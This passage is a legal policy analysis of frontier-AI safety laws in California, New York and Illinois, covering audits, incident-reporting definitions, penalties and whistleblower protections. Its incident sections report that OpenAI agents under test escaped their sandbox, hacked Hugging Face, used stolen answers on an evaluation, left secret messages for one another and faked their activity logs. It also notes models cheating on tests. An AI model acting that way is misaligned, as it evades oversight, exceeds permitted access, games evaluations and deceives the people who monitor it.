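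The audit covers only part of the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described it as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, which is too broad, because incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor could certify a company that had failed to report a critical safety incident to the state, unless the failure also broke a promise in the company's framework. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* went further and described "independent inspections of AI systems". The auditor may need to look at a model to check a company's claims, but the auditor's task under the law is to determine whether the company did what it was supposed to do, not whether the model is safe.

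A compliance audit can still catch things that outsiders would miss. If a framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, an auditor with access to internal records can discover that one of the company's four models was tested a month after its release, which a reader of the company's website could not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification, which is fair when limited to verifying the company's own promises.

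The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can impose security rules, including making the auditor work on the developer's premises and restricting note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents that describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, but they make it harder for the auditor to do thorough work or defend its conclusions later.

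The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois has no system for licensing auditors, and the law does not require a company to change auditors after a set number of years. The law also does not define "financial interest". The phrase clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it covers a firm that earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it. The report would, however, have to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

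The first audit results may come some time after 1 January 2028, because audits and frameworks both become compulsory on that date and the law sets no deadline for an auditor to finish.

### A good audit of a bad framework

The biggest limitation is that a company can comply fully with a weak framework. For example, one hypothetical company promises not to release a model that can guide a novice through more than three of the ten steps in making a nerve agent until two outside teams have tested its safeguards. If it releases such a model after only one team has finished, the auditor has to report a material deviation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. A second hypothetical company promises only that its executives will "consider expert advice" about such a model. Its model can guide a novice through nine steps, but the auditor finds that the company complied because the executives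 read a two-page memo from an expert and discussed it for half an hour before approving the release.

Because this kind of audit checks a company against its own promises, a safer company that promised more can get a worse report. That gives developers some reason to promise less, and to be vague about it. Publishing the frameworks gives them a reason not to, since researchers and journalists can compare them, and a company that weakens its own has to publish a justification within 30 days. Whether that is enough will depend on how closely people look at what companies publish.

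Earlier drafts of the California and New York bills contained partial remedies, neither of which Illinois adopted. California's July 2025 draft would have had the auditor assess whether the developer's protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell if the developer had followed it. The first two versions of New York's bill would have required protocols to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" compliance.

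New York's abandoned audit would also have been much more demanding than Illinois's, even though Illinois copied its wording. In both texts, the auditor checks compliance with "this section". In early versions of New York's bill, that section banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required appropriate safeguards, so an auditor would have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Illinois put the same words into a section with no safety standard beyond the company's own, so its auditor would judge safety only against that standard.

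There is a case for a narrower audit, because auditors can check whether a test took place, but experts still disagree about how much testing is enough, and few firms have experience of judging it. The Foundation for American Innovation, writing about the federal FRONTIER Act, described a way to separate the two jobs, in which licensed organisations would assess whether a framework is adequate and an auditor would certify that the company follows it. Illinois's law includes only the audit of whether the company follows its framework.

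### Who objected, and to what

In its letter against the RAISE Act, the coalition argued that audits and testing would slow innovation and hurt "upstart" developers most. It also warned that the bill might require approval before a company could release or significantly update a model. None of the three prints required such approval. The audit was annual and did not delay releases, and an upstart would have had to spend more than $100 million on computation before the main duties applied. The coalition's objection to a preventive regime in general was stronger, since the ban did require developers to apply a vague standard before anything had gone wrong.

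In New York, Gounardes accused technology and venture capital companies of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". The text that Hochul first offered him had already been through a round of industry objections in Sacramento.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed the Illinois law, including its audit requirement. This may be partly because the audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. A company that already publishes a framework and mostly follows it has little to fear from that check, and a good report could be useful to it. Agreeing to an audit that judged its safeguards against an outside standard would have been a much bigger concession for OpenAI.

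Levi and colleagues noted that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Republicans in the Illinois legislature still voted for this one. Pritzker blamed the federal government for the state's need to act, saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

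Illinois has prepared for the possibility that Congress will act. In California and New York, a developer can follow an approved federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. Illinois allows a federal standard to replace its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits that cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit does not. This clause would not protect the Illinois law if Congress expressly pre-empted it.

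### Two halves of a stronger law

New York requires a detailed framework but no independent check of it, while Illinois requires an independent audit but lets the framework describe only the company's general approach. A developer that operates in both states will probably publish one framework for both, and the detail New York requires would then give the Illinois auditor more specific commitments to test. For example, the New York office might object if the second invented company wrote only that it would "consider expert advice", and an Illinois auditor could check whether the company kept any more specific promise it made instead.

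That depends on the New York office enforcing the words "in detail" and on the company not writing a separate, vaguer document for Illinois. Some people in New York would prefer a direct solution. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the act leaves outside assessment "almost entirely to developer discretion" and argues for making it compulsory. A 2026 bill in the New York State Legislature, S. 10373, would give a "third party verifier" access to a large developer's unredacted documents and ban payment that depends on the verdict. Developers could choose their verifier only until 2029.

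## Must developers report a serious incident before anyone is hurt?

All three state laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but in most cases only after someone has died or been injured. States depend on these reports to learn about problems sooner than an annual audit would reveal them.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI. The table compares the July 2025 draft of SB 53, as the Assembly privacy committee amended it, with the enacted text in AGORA. A model's weights are its numerical parameters, so anyone who copies them has the model.

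| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Reportable once it causes harm | The same |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
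| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not an incident |

Under the enacted law, only deception can be reportable before a model has harmed anyone. The September amendments narrowed the category on model weights by adding "that results in death or bodily injury", and the one on deception by adding "and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category and deleted the category on thresholds, which the committee had added in July. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed limiting some categories to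 incidents that "actually result in harm" as one of the concessions to opponents.

The change to the category on weights may matter most. Suppose that in March a thief copies the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer notices the same day. The July draft would have given the developer 15 days to report the theft. Under the enacted law, the developer has no duty to report it until the stolen copy injures someone. If three people fall ill in October, seven months after the theft, the 15 days start then at the earliest, and only if the developer learns of the connection.

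The second category has the highest bar, because the harm has to pass the casualty or damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government and the public would already know about an event of that size.

### The deadlines

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, five times as long as the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act and asked whether SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline was fast enough. It kept the deadline but added that developers must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

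The committee's example of such an emergency was a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. Read literally, the enacted law does not cover that example, because the 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident. An unreleased weapon has not yet harmed anyone, and the model has not necessarily deceived its developer. SB 53 would therefore not require the company to call the police, though any responsible company would do so anyway.

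### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the other two laws share its definition and would probably have given the same result.

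Three of the four categories clearly do not apply. There is no report that anyone stole or altered a model's weights. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but the breach injured nobody, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

That leaves deception, which has three elements, all of which must be present. Arnold and Llerena found each of them uncertain.

**Deceptive techniques.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may just have used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

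The evidence has since become stronger. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they reported in late August. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is hard to explain except as an attempt to mislead its readers.

SB 53 excludes deceptive behaviour from this category of incident if it occurs in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion probably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion. It also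 doesn't apply to any other category of incident.

Arnold and Llerena thought **materially increased catastrophic risk** was the hardest element to satisfy. They argued that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass harm.

However, one could reasonably argue that the breach met this element. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. The breach lacked scale, but this element requires only a greater risk, not actual harm.

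The law does not explain how to measure the increase. Suppose the breach leads a developer to raise its estimate of the chance that its models will cause a billion-dollar cyberattack from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000. The risk is ten times as high, which sounds material, but there is still a 99.9% chance that no such attack will happen in a given year. The developer could defend either reporting the breach or not reporting it.

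A developer may also need weeks of investigation to find out what an incident demonstrates. Arnold and Llerena objected to requiring that information before a report, because reports are meant to produce it.

### Would the July draft have made a difference?

The July 2025 draft would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, under either of two categories.

The first is loss of control, which the draft covered if it damaged property, with no minimum amount. The draft counted intangible property, so $10,000 worth of ruined data would have been enough. OpenAI could have argued that its models copied data without damaging it, and KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the models had taken any customer or partner data. But Arnold and Llerena wrote that the breach imposed a real cost on Hugging Face, and the draft would have counted even a small loss of property.

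The second is deception. Without the phrase legislators added in September, only the first two elements would have remained, and both look likely to be met given the METR and Redwood findings. The September amendments therefore probably determined the result.

The deleted category on thresholds might also have applied, depending on how OpenAI had classified the unreleased model. A clearer case came in August, when OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If the threshold had not been reached before, the July draft would have required a report to the attorney general within 15 days. Under the enacted law, reaching a threshold is not an incident.

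A mandatory report on the July breach might not have reached the state before OpenAI's own announcement, but reports on earlier events could have made more difference. Mission Local reported that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If OpenAI knew about the hijacking at the time, the draft's property clause could have required it to tell the attorney general weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

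Neither version would have produced much detail. Under SB 53, a report consists of the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how difficult the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The August investigation did not answer all of these questions either. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

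### What officials and OpenAI did next

At an Assembly privacy committee hearing on the breach on 10 August, Jonathan Snow said that it "did not meet the threshold". Snow is a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why this breach was not reportable. Snow was clearly right about the three categories that require harm. His answer on deception is more doubtful, and he gave it before METR and Redwood published their findings.

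SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have sent the office its own account. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Fifteen state attorneys general, none from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI on a different legal basis. They argued that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct and stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe. The breach was so hard to fit into laws that concentrate on released models partly because OpenAI was still testing the experimental model internally, although the press release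 described it as "released". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a separate investigation.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

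This definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely, and the word "could" means it would apply even if nobody had been harmed. But it is narrow and would not cover stolen weights, or a model that faked its logs without attacking another company. The request also emphasizes monitoring, but the state would learn nothing from monitoring unless developers also had to report what they found.

SB 53 already applies to many unreleased models. Its incident categories do not require a release, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. The main exception is a model partway through training. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations so far is below the threshold of 10^26, even if its developer plans to exceed it. For the models that attacked Hugging Face, the bigger obstacle to mandatory reporting was the conditions that legislators added in September 2025.

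OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. By then the legislature had approved SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists SB 813 and AB 1405 as the state's new laws on AI auditing, but neither is about incident reports. The definition of a critical safety incident apparently stayed the same, because in November Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

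Wiener seems to have changed his view of his own law over the summer. In July he told KQED that the law was "meaningful and impactful". In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

### How much should developers have to report?

In their July 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked legislators to remove "vague triggers" from the incident rules. False alarms are a real danger. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million internal tasks a week, and an agent deceives the company to get around a control in one of every 10,000. The July draft would have required about 100 reports a week, and a report of a serious breach could easily have been overlooked among them.

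Legislators therefore had good reason to narrow the deception category, but they could have chosen a clearer condition. Requiring unauthorised access to someone else's systems, for example, would exclude most routine cheating and include the Hugging Face breach. A developer could also confirm such access within hours, whereas it might never be sure whether there was "materially increased catastrophic risk".

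The worry about false alarms does not justify the change to the category on weights. The July wording was too broad, because an employee who opens a restricted file by mistake may have gained unauthorised access. But legislators could have limited it to cases where someone copies or alters the weights. Such cases should be rare, and the state would want to know about every one.

The associations also objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 largely addresses this by requiring only a short statement, which the developer can amend later. But the narrow definition makes the deadline harder to meet, because the developer must explain why the event qualifies, which can depend on facts it doesn't yet have. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the incident.

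The same letter argued that developers cannot report incidents in systems that other companies control. This is a fair point about models that customers have modified, although SB 53's reporting deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. The argument does not apply to a developer's own internal tests.

Security is a better reason for caution, because a detailed report could help attackers by describing a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider security before they pass them on. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary that leaves out developers' names. These protections should be enough for a short notice, but the fuller reports that Arnold and Llerena want would need stronger ones. Secrecy also has a drawback, since even if SB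 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would not have had to tell the public or Hugging Face.

The case for reporting near misses rests partly on experience in other fields. Governor Newsom's working group noted that governments use reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses to spot hazards. The legislature seems to have accepted this reasoning, since it wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A definition that mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been hurt does not serve that purpose well.

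Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for required reporting because it puts companies that disclose at a disadvantage. OpenAI described the breach publicly and then faced an investigation, a letter from 15 attorneys general and weeks of criticism. A rival that kept quiet about a similar incident would have avoided this. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards. The other developers may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to disclose them.

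A broader reporting duty could discourage developers from monitoring their models closely, because they must report only the incidents they discover. OpenAI's proposal would address this by making monitoring compulsory.

Monitoring is expensive, though. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Legislators could limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with frameworks, and still require every frontier developer to send a short notice when it finds a serious breach. Such a notice would have been little extra work for OpenAI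 in July, since the company voluntarily published more than that.

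## Can the duties be enforced?

SB 53 turns the promises in a large developer's framework into legal duties. The company chooses what to promise, so it has a large say in what the state can enforce.

### From promise to penalty

Under the penalty clause, which appears in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for any of four failures:

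- failing to publish a required document, or to send it to the state;
- making a false or misleading statement of a kind that the law prohibits;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

California's attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

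SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue still has the baseline duties, but the law sets no penalty for ignoring them. The attorney general might be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The penalty for a breach cannot exceed $1 million, however many victims there are. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers. If a company released a model without a safeguard it had promised in its framework, and the model helped someone kill 400 people, the company would owe at most $1 million for that breach. The victims' families would have to sue under ordinary negligence law.

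### Why a framework is hard to break

A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased model weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for any of them. One company might promise that two outside teams will each spend 100 hours attacking a model's safeguards before release. The attorney general could prove a breach of that promise with little more than the contracts and time sheets. Another company might promise safeguards "proportionate to the risk". The attorney general would then have to prove that the safeguards were disproportionate, probably through expert witnesses who disagreed with the company's.

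The attorney general has one possible way to challenge a vague framework. The first failure on the list is not publishing a "compliant" document, so the attorney general could argue that a framework with almost no content doesn't describe an approach and so doesn't comply. Nobody has yet tested how much description is enough.

A company can also change the promises in its framework. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could drop the second outside team on 1 March, release its model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that the old framework still applied on 2 March, because the law requires a company to publish the framework it follows. The text doesn't settle this. Changing the framework should not, however, excuse an earlier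 breach.

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety programmes. Companies can still do this under SB 53, but they must do it in public, which will deter some more than others.

The September 2025 amendments added an exemption for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Executives who sincerely claim that their test environment is secure after ignoring three weeks of alarms probably don't qualify. The exemption applies only to statements, so it doesn't cover a company that breaks its framework by honest mistake.

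Redactions also make the duties harder to enforce in practice. Under SB 53, a developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general may need a subpoena to find out exactly what a company promised.

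### What the maximum penalties mean

The table below shows the highest penalties each text allowed for developers. New York's original figures come from the Assembly committee, and the current figures for all three states come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The last column shows the maximum first penalty for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

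| Text | First violation | Later violations | First penalty as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 10% of the cost of training computation | 30% of that cost | 2% for a $100 million model |
| SB 53, before September 2025 | $10 million | $10 million | 2% |
| SB 53, enacted | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | 2% |
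| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | $1 million | $3 million | 0.2% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | 0.2% |

SB 1047's maximum penalties would have risen with the cost of the computation used to train a model. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computation, so those maximums would always have exceeded $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislators chose those two figures in 2025, but as fixed amounts. For a training run that used $1 billion worth of computation, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times what SB 53 allows. But SB 1047 mostly reserved its penalties for actual harm or imminent danger, whereas SB 53 lets the state penalise a broken promise even if it hurt nobody.

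A company at the $500 million revenue floor takes in $1 million about every 17 hours. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds. Even the earlier maximum of $10 million, about 13 minutes of Alphabet's revenue, would hardly have deterred it. The September cut therefore made more difference to companies near the floor.

SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation but does not explain how to count violations. If a company keeps a model on sale for 90 days without a promised safeguard, it might have committed one violation or 90, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million.

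Suppose a promised test would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company $20 million in sales. If the company expects a one-in-four chance that the attorney general will sue and win, the expected penalty for skipping the test is at most $250,000 for a single violation. Under the earlier draft, the maximum would have been $2.5 million, still far less than the lost sales. A company that keeps the promise is probably more worried about its reputation, or that a proven breach could help plaintiffs in other lawsuits, than about the fine.

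### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI classifies its models' dangers. A model in that category might help people cause serious harm through cyberattacks, especially automated ones.

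*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The group said the framework required special safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

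OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

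Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier explained SB 1047's amendments for one of that bill's sponsors, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the new model fell short on autonomy, because an older, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

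The Midas Project seems right on that last point. OpenAI wrote the framework, knew that the model had reached the high category, and noticed the ambiguity in time to address it in the safety report. It could have amended the framework first and published a justification, which is all SB 53 requires. If the explanation in the safety report changed the requirement, the company arguably had to follow that procedure anyway.

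Even so, the attorney general would have trouble winning the case. A court would first have to interpret an ambiguous promise. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI's. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies to a document that a company writes and the state enforces. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would then have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which even OpenAI has no reliable way to test.

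Ambiguity would also help the company against a second possible charge, making a false statement about its compliance. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If that was wrong, an unclear framework would make it easier to argue that the statement was reasonable. A developer with a precise framework could not use either defence.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

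### What the attorney general has done

In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny investigating the complaint, but told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety. Rob Bonta's public actions since then have concerned OpenAI's escaped models, not GPT-5.3-Codex.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. That week he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

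Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, deliberately removed protections from models during experiments, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the breach that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

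That last allegation closely resembles the fourth failure on SB 53's list, if the policies were part of OpenAI's framework. But the complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so the case may still involve SB 53.

Bonta is probably using older laws because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, and he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The older laws also don't require him to show that the breach involved a catastrophic risk or met the definition of a critical safety incident. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, but a company that misleads thousands of people may have committed thousands of violations.

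The complaint also says OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to Bonta, the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, a subpoena is a poor substitute for a duty to report such incidents when they happen.

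Private groups have taken a similar route. SB 53 gives the public no right to enforce its duties, so four advocacy organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites agents that tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. The groups are seeking an injunction, but one obstacle is that private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property themselves.

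### Who may raise the alarm

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the attorney general. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both of the documents that the group needed to compare. If a company claims to have run a test that it skipped, outsiders have nothing to compare the claim with, and the state will probably learn of it only from an insider.

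The September 2025 amendments reduced the number of insiders protected as whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The enacted law protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors, and the Assembly committee noted that this left out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

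A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with the power to act on the report. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response.

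Suppose three people at a company learn that it skipped a biological-weapons test promised in its framework. The first, a member of the safety team, is a covered employee, so SB 53 protects them if they tell the attorney general. The second sells software subscriptions and is not a covered employee. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 makes it illegal for the company to break its framework, so the salesperson has some protection. The third is a red-teamer on a six-month contract. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, and the general law, as the committee describes it, refers only to employees.

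If the framework never promised the test, skipping it breaks no law, so the salesperson can't rely on the general statute. The safety employee can still report the danger. The red-teamer, who may understand the danger best, again has no protection under either law.

Under SB 53, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue or start an administrative action, but can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A court could order the company to stop retaliating, but the law itself provides no damages for lost pay or harm to the employee's career.

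Illinois protects the same narrow group of employees. The version of New York's bill that passed has no section protecting employees or contractors. The Assembly committee described the bill as protecting both, with penalties of $10,000 per violation, but it was citing the "A" print.

### Was existing law enough?

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed any special whistleblower rules. In their September 2025 letter, they said that existing law protected employees who reported illegal acts or unsafe working conditions, and that a separate standard for one industry would cause confusion. They also argued that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, because researchers working on something new may reasonably disagree about what is risky.

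Governor Newsom's working group had already identified the weakness in this argument. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may endanger the public without breaking any law, and a statute that protects only reports of illegal conduct wouldn't then protect someone who reported it. SB 53 largely closed that gap by making the policy binding. The associations' argument is therefore stronger now than when they made it, but it still doesn't hold for contractors or for anyone who reports a danger that the framework overlooks.

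Bonta's lawsuit supports a broader version of their view, because he found older laws useful against a frontier developer. But he sued four months after the attack and is still arguing with OpenAI over records. Under SB 53, the state is supposed to learn about dangers earlier.

The associations also objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for a right to cure, which would give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise them. But $1 million is the maximum fine, and a court has to consider severity. It is unlikely to fine a company that much for forgetting to list a language that its model supports.

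A right to cure would make sense for mistakes of that kind, which do no harm if the company corrects them within two months, but much less sense for a missing safeguard. If SB 53 had included this right, a developer could have released a dangerous model without the promised protections, added them on day 59 and paid no penalty, even though the public had been exposed until then. Legislators could have limited the right to clerical errors in published documents. They rejected it entirely but cut the maximum penalty by 90%, which was worth more than a right to cure to the companies most likely to be penalized.

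Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted him when arguing against the law as a national standard.

### What California has yet to settle

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the attorney general must start publishing annual anonymized summaries of whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether employees have reported many violations or none.

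In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors view the law more favourably than its critics do. They describe it as a way to produce evidence for later policy by having companies design their own precautions and government bodies check the companies' claims. But they also list basic choices California still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

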